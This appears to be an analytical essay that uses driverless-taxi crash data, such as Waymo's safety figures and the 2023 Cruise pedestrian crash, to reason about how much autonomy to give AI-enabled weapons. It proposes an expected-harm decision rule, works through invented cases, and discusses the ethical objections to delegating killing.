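Restricting a car to narrower conditions makes it safer because it meets unfamiliar situations less often. Suppose a car makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 100,000 familiar situations and 1 of every 100 unfamiliar ones. If 1 per cent of the situations it meets are unfamiliar, it makes about 11 serious mistakes per 100,000 situations, 10 of them in unfamiliar ones. On streets where only 1 situation in 10,000 is unfamiliar, the same car makes about 1 per 100,000.

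Limits on location are the easiest to enforce, since the route planner can reject any trip that leaves the mapped area. Limits on weather and light are harder to enforce because conditions can change during a trip. A car that can no longer drive safely is supposed to reach a *minimal risk condition*, usually by pulling over and stopping. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that this name overstates the car's safety, because the industry's definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

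Stopping can also do harm, especially when a power cut stops many cars at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stalled at them. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that the taxis held up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them.

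Operators also tighten the operating conditions after a failure. In April 2026 an empty Waymo in San Antonio slowed for a flooded road and then drove into the water, although its software had detected that it might be too deep. According to HeadTopics, Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service areas while it worked on a fix. This was sensible, but such restrictions exclude only hazards that someone has already encountered or imagined.

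### What kinds of crash the cars have

Cummings has used the cars' crashes to argue about weapons. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, sorted crashes into four categories, drawing on the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. She describes the analysis as covering San Francisco, and her chart gives these shares for California in 2023:

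| Category | Share of crashes | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% | The car brakes hard for nothing and the vehicle behind hits it |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | Another road user does something the car did not anticipate |
| Missed detections | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate |
| Planning mistakes | 7% | The car perceives a cyclist correctly but chooses a bad path |

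These false detections are only possible ones, because Cummings infers them from rear-end collisions. Human-driven cars are hit from behind in about 30 per cent of their crashes, so she considers a rate of 50 per cent for driverless cars a cause for concern. But a driverless car may also be hit after braking for a real cyclist, or after braking for a real hazard sooner than the driver behind expects. To separate these cases from false detections, an analyst would need to compare what the car's software detected with what its cameras recorded.

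She also writes that developers had anticipated only the missed detections and planning mistakes, and that the two larger categories emerged after the cars went onto public roads. If she is right, the developers did not foresee the kinds of crash that made up 83 per cent of the total, so they could not have written operating conditions to exclude them.

### The Cruise crash

Cummings's main example of an unexpected action is a crash in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. An empty taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light changed, both cars moved off, and a pedestrian started to cross on the far side of the junction against her signal. Koopman pieced together what followed from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned:

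| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crossing. The taxi predicts that she will clear its lane in time and keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.8 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends commands to brake and steer |
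| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| +1.8 | The taxi stops, and a twentieth of a second later moves off to pull over |
| +5 | Remote staff have connected by now, with the taxi already moving |
| +8.8 | The taxi stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the taxi's predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for a collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the taxi tracked her only intermittently. It could have avoided her completely by braking as soon as she entered its lane. When the taxi hit her, it misclassified the impact as a blow from the side and started to pull over. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the taxi stopped only because a wheel was slipping. If it had not stopped, it might have dragged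 her up to 100 feet.

Cummings writes that the car predicted this collision at least seven seconds ahead and sped up anyway. Koopman's timeline does not support this. At that point the car had predicted only that the pedestrian would cross its lane, and its collision checker did not give a warning until 0.4 seconds before impact. The timeline better fits Cummings's broader point that these cars cannot imagine what might happen and drive defensively.

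Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian in such an incident as "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The investigators thought that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved, and that an attentive driver would not have driven on after the impact without checking. Yet nothing about the place, speed or weather would have kept the taxi off the road that evening. Cruise had permission to operate there without a driver, and the taxi was below the speed limit. Restricting the operating conditions makes such situations rarer but cannot exclude them from an ordinary street.

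The manoeuvre intended to make the car safe caused further injury. To pull over safely, the car had to detect what was around and underneath it, but its perception had just failed. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed an override from the remote staff before moving again. That would put moving after a collision at level 5 on the ten-level scale and leave the level of autonomy for the rest of the driving unchanged. So a designer who restricts the operating conditions still has to choose a level of autonomy for the unexpected events that occur within them.

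### How often the cars crash

The crash rates are much more favourable to driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver in and around five US cities. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives the company's latest figures as 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent lower than the 3.77 for human drivers. At intersections, the taxis were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, while human drivers would have had about 404.

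Waymo calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes in the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its taxis drive most, so the human drivers also get the benefit of the restricted streets. Waymo then raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would be 74 per cent, so the result does not depend on it.

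Waymo produces these figures itself, although its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers, one of which covered the first 7.1 million miles. IIHS checked Waymo's record independently, using data from 2021 to 2024. It counted the crashes that its researchers judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. With only 64 crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60 to 76 per cent because of chance alone. The institute also found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. However, the reduction in all the crashes it counted was only 35 per cent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate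 was 4 per cent higher than the human one.

The most impressive figure, a 95 per cent reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths, is based on very few crashes. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that this means 55 fewer crashes, which implies that Waymo had about three and human drivers would have had about 58. It adds that Waymo has not driven enough miles to give a separate figure for deaths.

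Empty cars are another possible source of bias. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger, and an empty taxi has nobody inside to injure. But empty seats can explain little of the 82 per cent reduction in crashes in which any vehicle's airbag opened, or the 93 per cent reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians, that Waymo also reported in the data to March 2026. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. It also cannot show how the taxis would cope with snow, since the cities involved get hardly any.

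The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who think the figures mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. That is a fair objection to the claim that the software perceives a street better than an attentive person does. It matters less to a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, because the city has to compare them with the drivers it already has.

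### Why both accounts can be true

Cummings's crash categories and Waymo's crash rates seem to describe different machines. But her percentages are shares of the crashes that happened, and they don't depend on how many there were. Waymo's injury crashes to March 2026, over 220.6 million miles, show how far the two can diverge:

| | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear injury crashes | 139 | 73 |
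| All injury crashes | about 860 | about 155 |
| Front-to-rear share | 16% | 47% |

The number of rear-end crashes fell by nearly half, but their share of all crashes almost tripled because the other kinds fell much further. We would therefore expect a car that rarely causes any other kind of crash to have a high share of rear-end crashes, even if it never brakes for a phantom obstacle.

This does not rule out false detections. Some of the 73 crashes may have begun with one, and Waymo's improvement over human drivers is smaller for front-to-rear crashes than for most other kinds. It is reasonable to believe that Waymo's taxis crash much less than people do and that they still make perceptual mistakes few people would make.

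### What the remote staff do

Cummings goes further and argues that no company operates an actual self-driving car. They all employ remote staff who interpret scenes for the cars or take control of them, so she considers any claim that AI drives better than people false.

Remote staff mostly give advice, according to the companies that run driverless cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters from seven companies, found that these staff generally do not steer, brake or accelerate. They answer questions when a car cannot proceed or its software cannot determine how to. Tesla is an exception, since its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

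Waymo's staffing figures allow a rough upper limit on how much help its cars get from remote staff. Waymo says that in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours of work a week, or just under two minutes per ride. The assistants therefore cannot be driving the cars or watching them continuously, but they could be answering a short question on nearly every ride.

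Remote staff are also too slow to prevent most collisions, so the car has to handle the last second before a crash without them. Waymo told the senator that a signal takes an average of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and its US staff, and 250 milliseconds for staff overseas. With overseas staff, a car at 25 mph travels more than 5 metres during the round trip, and further while the person decides what to do.

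Cummings is right that the safety record reflects both the cars and their staff, and that outsiders cannot separate the two. A remote assistant may prevent a crash by resolving a confusing scene early. But her conclusion goes too far, because the cars did most of the driving in that record. Remote assistance also resembles an arrangement she recommended in 2014, in which a human coaches highly automated machines. It works on the road because a taxi that cannot interpret a scene can usually stop and wait for an answer.

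### The school buses

A stopped school bus with flashing red lights should be an easy case for a driverless car. In Texas, for example, drivers must stop and stay stopped, and Cummings thought software might follow established rules like this one well.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records how Waymo's taxis illegally passed stopped school buses. The taxis first stopped or slowed for the buses, so they had detected them. But Waymo had designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, some taxis calculated that they were in the bus's way and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025 and filed a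 recall in December.

The update may not have been enough. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The streets and the weather were the same before and after the August release. The reliability of an approval for given operating conditions therefore depends on how well the current software has been tested, and when every vehicle runs the same release, they all have the same fault. The fault would not have shown up in the crash rate, because no taxi had hit a child.

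Asking a human did not reliably solve the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear daylight. A Waymo taxi stopped for a bus and sent remote staff a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Stopping and referring the case was what a cautious designer would want, but the human's answer was wrong. In replies to Senator Markey over the next few months, the companies said their software would ignore dangerous advice.

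### What carries over to war

Cummings expects AI weapons to show the same faults as the cars, and adds that weapons move too fast for meaningful human oversight. The faults probably do carry over, but the cars' good safety record is much harder to reproduce because it depends on preparation that war seldom allows.

Before Waymo opens in a new city, people drive its cars around to map the streets. An army can map a town from the air, but shelling changes the streets, and no map shows where the residents will be tomorrow. Waymo also expanded slowly, opening to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, and learned from its mistakes as it went. A force that has to fight in a new country next month cannot expand gradually like this.

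It also cannot easily collect enough cases to measure a low error rate. By the 3/*n* rule given earlier, showing that a weapon attacks the wrong thing in fewer than 1 in 1,000 engagements takes about 3,000 engagements without a mistake. Waymo's taxis meet that many other vehicles very quickly, but a missile battery may fire a few dozen times in a war.

Designers can also make a car brake for anything that might be a person. Braking unnecessarily usually causes only minor damage, though this "phantom braking" has led to some serious injuries and deaths. A perception system that is safe in a taxi because it errs towards detecting obstacles could be very dangerous in a weapon that treats what it detects as targets.

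Other drivers, moreover, want to avoid a collision, while an enemy gains from causing mistakes. In the earlier example, narrow conditions cut a car's serious mistakes to about 1 per 100,000 encounters by making unfamiliar encounters rare. An opponent who made half of the encounters unfamiliar would raise the rate to about 500 per 100,000. The enemy can also create conditions in which a weapon is not approved to attack. If it is not allowed to attack through smoke, for example, the enemy can burn tyres to stop it. Civilians are safer if the weapon then holds fire, but its commander loses the use of it and will be tempted to widen the approved conditions without new tests.

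Conditions at sea and in the air come closer to those that made the taxis work, because there are fewer objects, radar has a long range, and little blocks the view. Even so, the crew of the Vincennes mistook an airliner for a fighter over open water. Conditions can also change faster than they do for the taxis. A taxi's map of a street may stay accurate for months, but civilian ships can return to an empty patch of sea within hours, so somebody has to keep checking that the conditions still hold.

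Behind its own lines, an army can reproduce much of what Waymo did. It can map the road between two depots, send the same supply trucks along it every day with drivers aboard, and remove the drivers once the trucks' driving record is good enough. Unless the road is under attack, a truck that can't interpret its surroundings can stop and signal for help, and it never has to classify anyone as an enemy.

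## Choosing the level of autonomy for weapons: a decision rule and three cases

Unlike a supply truck, a weapon has to classify people and vehicles as enemies, and it often cannot stop and wait for help. Under Cummings's rule, a commander considers how well the machine perceives, but the rule does not settle what to do when the machine perceives slightly worse than a person and the person may answer too late. A commander can decide by estimating five quantities.

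### The rule

Let *m* be the chance that the machine, deciding alone, attacks something it should not, and *h* the chance that a human does. *E* is the cost of a wrong attack. If the machine has to wait for the human, *d* is the chance that the decision comes too late, and *D* is the cost of being late. Letting the machine decide costs *m* × *E* on average, and waiting for the human costs *h* × *E* + *d* × *D*. Autonomy is therefore the better choice when

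(*m* − *h*) × *E* < *d* × *D*

The left side is the extra harm from the machine's poorer perception, and the right side is the harm from the human's delay. The harms need no unit, because only their ratio affects the answer.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a fuller test of this kind for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect faults. It requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the benefits of right decisions and the harm from wrong ones, and the probability of a fault. The shorter rule leaves out missed targets, which is reasonable only if the machine and the person miss about equally often.

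A plane crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows how the rule can favour automation for a single action. The pilots of a Boeing 757 reacted immediately to a warning that they were about to hit the ground, but did not retract the speed brake they had extended earlier. Inagaki (2003) writes in *Adaptive Automation* that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash. He finds it hard to imagine anyone wanting the speed brake and maximum thrust at once, so *m* for this action is close to zero. The pilots also had no time to notice their mistake.

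Inagaki argues more broadly that designers should ask who does what *and when*, because a person who is better at a task than the machine may lose that advantage when tired or short of time. So *m* and *h* must be the error rates for the situation at hand, including the weather, the type of target and the state of the operator. For example, an operator watching ten drones has a different *h* from an operator watching one. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) models this formally by making the expected loss from the human's decision depend on how many tasks the machine refers.

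All the numbers in the three cases below are invented. They show how the rule works, not how good any weapon is.

### Ship defence against missiles

A missile is approaching a ship, and the crew can either let an automatic gun fire on its own or approve each engagement themselves. Suppose *m* is 2 per cent, *h* is 1 per cent, *E* is 100, *d* is 50 per cent and *D* is 1,000. The expected harm is 0.01 × 100 = 1 from the machine's extra errors and 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 from the human's delay, so the rule favours autonomy. It would still do so if a wrong engagement were a hundred times as harmful, because the expected harm from the machine's extra errors would rise only to 100.

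The calculation applies only when the approaching object is a missile. Responding late does no harm if the object is an airliner, so the crew also need to know what share of approaching objects are missiles. If *m* and *h* are the chances of firing at a harmless object, autonomy is the better choice only when more than about 1 approaching object in 500 is a missile. The share is easily that high during an attack, but very unlikely to be that high beside a busy civilian airport in peacetime.

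Navies have relied on such guns for decades. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* describes two, Phalanx and Goalkeeper, which engineers developed in the 1970s without AI. A person has to activate the gun, which then searches for, tracks and fires at anything whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits the operators set. Crews use these guns as a last resort, supervise them while they run, and can physically disable them.

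When the crew switch the gun on, they in effect judge that missiles are now common enough to justify doing so. In Schraagen's view, AI that could tell friend from foe would make such a gun more intelligent but hardly more autonomous, whereas the ability to switch itself on would make it definitely more autonomous and also less predictable. The rule supports this distinction. Recognising friends would lower *m*, but a gun that switched itself on would also have to judge whether the ship was under attack, which may depend on information that its radar cannot provide.

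These guns also destroy friendly objects that match their criteria, and Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. An average error rate would not show how concentrated this danger is. A slow helicopter may be quite safe, while a friendly jet that approaches at the speed and angle of a missile is almost certain to be fired on. No navy appears to publish an error rate for either kind of aircraft.

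*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) models a veto alongside approval. A veto lets the crew stop wrong engagements without making the gun wait, but they may also stop correct ones. If the crew stopped a tenth of the gun's wrong engagements, they would reduce the expected harm by 0.1 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.2 per harmless object. If they also wrongly stopped the gun for 1 real missile in 1,000, and each of those missiles hit the ship, they would add 1 per missile. When most of the approaching objects are missiles, the veto does more harm than good.

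### Striking one person in a town

Now suppose a drone is looking for one particular man in a town. Let *m* be 20 per cent, *h* 10 per cent, *E* 1,000, *d* 20 per cent and *D* 10. The expected harm from the machine's extra errors is 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and the expected harm from the delay is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the human should decide. Under the rule, the machine could act alone only if its error rate were within 0.2 percentage points of the human's.

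However, the rule compares only two ways of attacking. If nobody attacks, the man gets away, which is a loss of 10, the same as for being late. An attack by the human carries an average loss of 100 from mistakes alone. With these numbers, the force should attack only if the officer is much surer than usual, with less than about a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. Leaving the decision to a human is therefore useful here only if the human is free to refuse and does so most of the time.

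Leaving out the option of not attacking also creates a loophole. Suppose the force gives its officers so many cases that *h* rises from 10 to 20 per cent. The machine is now no worse than the human, so the comparison is 0 against 2 and the rule favours autonomy. The force has justified autonomy by overworking its officers, although either option would strike the wrong person one time in five. A commander can avoid this by also comparing both options with not attacking.

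Another arrangement requires the machine and the human to agree. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) tabulates the outcomes for weapons of this kind. A protected person or building is harmed only if both the operator and the software fail to recognise it, but either can also stop a legitimate attack by mistake. If their errors were independent, a wrong strike would occur in 0.2 × 0.1 = 2 per cent of cases, giving an expected loss of 20. That is much lower than 100 but still twice the loss from letting the man go.

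Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, says that drones have already attacked people without a human decision. According to Homeland Security Newswire, he says that ten drones lost their communications link during a Ukrainian test of a "Terminator mode", then found and attacked targets themselves. They reportedly killed Russian soldiers. The test reportedly took place around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut (Small Wars Journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, 2026), but the report only surfaced on 10 June 2026.

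Nobody has confirmed this, and Kokhanovskyy has a commercial interest in the technology. Craig S. Smith adds in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the drones searched a defined area and sent back no video. They therefore could not show their operators what they had hit, and any count of mistakes would have to come from another observer. If nearly everyone in the area was a Russian soldier, even crude software would seldom have targeted the wrong side. But *m* should also include anyone who was wounded or trying to surrender, and without video, attacks on these people are the easiest errors to miss.

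People have claimed the first use of such a weapon before. Schraagen mentions a disputed case in Libya in 2020 and a 2023 New Scientist article that described a Ukrainian drone as the first confirmed case. Such claims are hard to check because outsiders can seldom tell whether a person chose the target.

### A chosen vehicle and a jammed radio

In many drone attacks, a pilot picks a vehicle on the video and the enemy jams the radio link during the final approach. The commander has to decide beforehand whether the software may finish the attack or the drone must circle until the link returns. Suppose the software loses the vehicle and hits something else 3 per cent of the time, a pilot who gets the picture back hits the wrong thing 1 per cent of the time, *E* is 500, *d* is 80 per cent and *D* is 20. The difference in error rates multiplied by *E* is 0.02 × 500 = 10, which is less than *d*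 × *D* = 0.8 × 20 = 16, so the rule narrowly favours letting the software finish the attack.

When the two sides are this close, the rule needs a correction. It charges the human for possible mistakes even when the human is too late to attack at all. The correct cost of waiting is *d* × *D* + (1 − *d*) × *h* × *E*, which here is 16 + 1 = 17. Applied to all three cases, this gives the following average costs:

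| Case | Machine decides | Wait for the human | Do not attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | 2 | 500.5 | 1,000 |
| One person in a town | 200 | 82 | 10 |
| Chosen vehicle, jammed link | 15 | 17 | 20 |

For the vehicle, a fairly small change in most of the numbers reverses the answer. The next table changes one of them at a time:

| Quantity | Assumed value | Waiting becomes better if it is |
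|---|---|---|
| Machine's error rate, *m* | 3% | above 3.4% |
| Human's error rate, *h* | 1% | (no value is low enough) |
| Cost of a wrong attack, *E* | 500 | above about 571 |
| Chance of being too late, *d* | 80% | below about 67% |
| Cost of being late, *D* | 20 | below 17.5 |

The pilot's skill cannot change the answer, because even a perfect pilot is usually cut off. The machine's error rate is the number most likely to change it. If testers counted 15 errors in 500 approaches, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 4.9 per cent, and they would need around 7,000 approaches to estimate it to within 0.4 percentage points. A decoy or a dust cloud can also raise the error rate far above 3.4 per cent without anyone at the base finding out.

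The harm from a mistake can also jump. If the truck leaves an open field and enters a market, *E* may increase tenfold, and the pilot cannot see this while the link is jammed. Little can change in three seconds but a good deal can in three minutes, so the permission to finish alone should expire soon after the pilot last saw the target.

Improving the drone's link to its pilot may be simpler than improving its software. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot block. If the cable cuts the chance of being too late from 80 to 10 per cent, the expected loss from keeping the pilot in control falls from 17 to 6.5. The software's error rate would have to fall from 3 to 1.3 per cent to match that. But a cable can snag or break, and it limits how far the drone can fly.

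Kramer reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (New York Times, 2026) that both armies in Ukraine already use software for what they call the "last mile". A remote pilot selects the target, and the software steers the drone into it. Smith describes earlier systems that could navigate alone and keep operating under jamming, but still needed a person to choose what to attack. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are now increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming cuts off the operator. In that case no pilot has chosen the target, so an error rate from tests of last-mile guidance no longer applies.

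Kramer writes that self-targeting drones can hunt for objects with greater precision than a human pilot. But *m* can't be calculated from a hit rate, even an exact one. If 80 drones in 100 hit the chosen vehicle, the other 20 may all have crashed in empty fields, or several may have hit an ambulance. An army that wants more hits has reason to count them, but to apply the rule, someone must also find out what happened to the drones that missed.

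The calculation also leaves out the danger to pilots, who have become prime targets. If keeping a pilot near the front adds more than 2 to the cost of attacking with a pilot in the loop, autonomy's narrow advantage here doubles. Moving the pilots farther back would avoid that danger, if the link could still reach the drone.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer reports that people had programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, and that software was to choose the exact object to strike once it got close, most likely propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone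 with such a system killing civilians.

The investigators found no antenna through which an operator could have steered the drone. This alone is weak evidence of autonomy, because a drone without an antenna could follow a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out. The onboard computer, a small Nvidia module called a Jetson Orin, is better evidence. Its contents were not encrypted, and Ukrainian officials say they found pictures of the terrain for navigation and code listing the kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

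That reading of the code comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the computers inside two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were. But Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet that summarised the investigation, notes that the original article does not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Software was probably choosing targets in Zaporizhzhia that month, but it is somewhat less certain what this particular drone was doing in its last seconds.

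The drone's level of autonomy differed by function. People chose the destination, so that function was at level 1 on the ten-level scale. After launch, the drone had no link to an operator and did everything at level 10, including choosing the object. Whether this makes it an autonomous weapon depends partly on how large an area it searches. Schraagen cites Scharre and Horowitz, who distinguish guided munitions, which a person sends against a specific target, from weapons that search a broad area for any target of a certain class. A drone that searches for any propane tank at one gas station falls between the two.

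According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone failed to get round a building near the gas station, so its software probably did not mistake these three people for soldiers. If that account is right, the error was in flying. Machines usually fly well in open sky, but among buildings a drone has to perceive walls in time to avoid them. The error rate *m* therefore has to include everyone the weapon hits by accident on the way to its target, because counting only misidentified targets would leave these deaths out.

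Better perception would not necessarily have protected civilians, either. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at gas pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If the drone had perceived the building and the tanks correctly, it might have caused a larger explosion at a civilian gas station. The rule's user sets the value of *E*. Under the rule, a force that gives civilian deaths no weight will always choose autonomy, so the rule can guide only a force that wants to avoid killing civilians.

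Ukraine has tested autonomous drones against fuel storage sites and military equipment in Crimea. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said these tests had killed no civilians, according to Digital Trends. A fuel depot is large, stays in one place and looks like few other things, so the choice of targets should keep *m* low. However, Fedorov was vouching for his own government's programme, and it is hard to estimate the rate from an absence of civilian deaths in an unknown number of tests.

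### When nobody knows the error rate

A critic can object that the error rates the rule requires are missing. Inagaki quotes Sheridan as saying that comparing people with machines requires data specific to the context, and that these data are mostly unavailable. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had trained in virtual reality. Tests in virtual reality would not show how often it errs over a real city.

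A commander can use the worst value of *m* that the evidence allows. If the software completes 300 varied test approaches without an error, then by the 3/*n* rule *m* is no more than about 1 per cent in similar conditions. It could be much higher in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose the commander of the drones with jammed radios cautiously assumes that *m* is 10 per cent. Finishing the attack alone now has an expected loss of 50, compared with 17 for waiting and 20 for not attacking, so the drones should wait.

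A ship's captain can tolerate far more uncertainty about *m*, and under heavy missile attack does not need a good estimate of it. Even if the gun fired at every harmless object it detected, letting it fire without approval would still be better than waiting for approval whenever more than about 1 in 6 approaching objects was a missile. This may be why automatic ship guns seemed acceptable long before machines could recognise anything.

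Being pessimistic only about the machine would be unfair, since nobody has tested the operator in an unfamiliar situation either. If *m* and *h* could both be almost anything, the commander learns nothing from comparing them, and the useful comparison is between attacking and not attacking. Where letting a target go does little harm, uncertainty about both is a reason to hold fire, whether the machine or the operator would have made the decision.

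### Speed and rivals

Officials who want fewer limits on autonomous weapons often argue that their enemies will not accept any. British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and Semafor quotes one as saying "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO countries are having similar debates. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes the problem facing an operator who has very little time to veto an attack, while the enemy's weapon keeps fighting until it destroys its opponent.

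A faster enemy raises *d*, because the human is late more often, and may raise *D*, because being late does more damage. This is a strong reason to automate defences against missiles and drone swarms, but a much weaker one to automate the strike on the man in the town. Even if the human were always too late, the average harm would be 200 from a strike by the machine and 10 from letting the man go. He would have to be twenty times as dangerous as assumed for the two to be equal.

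An enemy's indifference to civilian deaths does not make a wrong strike by one's own side any less harmful. That indifference lets the enemy act faster, and a commander can account for that speed in *d* and *D* without copying the enemy's choice of *E*.

Acting on the argument from rivalry can also leave both sides worse off. Suppose two armies face the jammed-radio problem, and each army's human is late only 20 per cent of the time as long as the other army also waits for its humans. Each army then has an expected loss of 8 if it waits and 15 if it uses autonomy, so both prefer to wait. If one army automates and fights faster, the other's chance of being late rises to 80 per cent. Its expected loss from waiting rises to 17, so it automates too. Once both have automated, each has an expected loss of 15 instead of 8. In this example, an agreement to keep humans in the decision would therefore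 serve both armies.

Such an agreement would be hard to verify. A drone under human control can look the same from outside as one that picks its own targets, and in Zaporizhzhia investigators had to open the wreckage and read the code. If the Russians had encrypted it, outsiders might still be arguing about what the drone's missing antenna meant. Controls on hardware would not help much, since the drone's Nvidia computer costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but it is available through resale markets (Ruberry, 2026, *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*). Ukrainian military intelligence says it found one in a Russian cruise missile, made in March 2025, well after the export restrictions began.

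Another argument for autonomy does not depend on what rivals do. Kramer reports that some experts think weapons should one day be *required* to carry AI, because an artillery shell or an unguided bomb cannot perceive what it will hit. If a shell fired into a town would hit the wrong people half the time and a drone would do so a fifth of the time, the drone is better. This argument is good when the army would otherwise have fired the shell, but it fails if the drone's accuracy leads the army to attack in places where it would previously have held fire.

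### Refusing to delegate killing

Many opponents of autonomous weapons would reject this calculation whatever its result. Kramer reports that rights groups and the International Red Cross vehemently oppose AI weapons without humans in the loop, because robots would have to interpret international law to decide who is a legitimate target. Schraagen lists other objections, including that no human would be accountable and that the weapons dehumanise war. Ramos, the former Ranger officer, writes that AI computes rather than judges, and that computers strip people of their distinguishing features and compare patterns of pixels.

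Some of these objections depend on the machine's error rate and others do not. One way to separate them is to imagine a weapon that never attacks the wrong person. Someone who worries that software will confuse civilians with soldiers should have no complaint about it, but someone who thinks that only a human being may decide to kill another would still object, whatever the value of *m*. Cummings separated this ethical question from the technical one.

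Raising *E* does not express this moral objection, because the rule still favors autonomy whenever the machine makes fewer mistakes than the human, however large *E* is. If *E* were infinite, the rule would also forbid humans to attack, because they make mistakes too. People who hold the objection rule out autonomy before the calculation starts, much as a force that refuses to use poison gas does not first ask how well the gas would work.

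The refusal may lead to more innocent deaths. Suppose that one day the machine strikes the wrong person 5 per cent of the time and human officers 10 per cent. Over 100 strikes, insisting on a human would kill about five more innocent people. A defender of autonomy can ask what those five would think of the principle. The objector can answer that the army could cancel the strikes, which would save all ten. That is a good answer where holding fire does little harm, but it is much harder to justify to a town under missile attack.

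Accountability is a separate matter, and autonomy does not always remove it. In Zaporizhzhia, somebody sent an armed drone to a gas station in a city, and that person is still responsible even though software picked the tank. The accountability gap is more serious when a weapon does something that nobody intended or could reasonably have expected. Homeland Security Newswire lists the people who might then blame one another: the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that approved it.

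Meeting the moral objection also takes more than ordinary human approval. An officer who must accept or reject the software's choice within ten seconds formally makes the decision to kill, but can hardly consider the person who will die. Anyone who thinks killing requires human judgement should object to that arrangement almost as much as to full autonomy.

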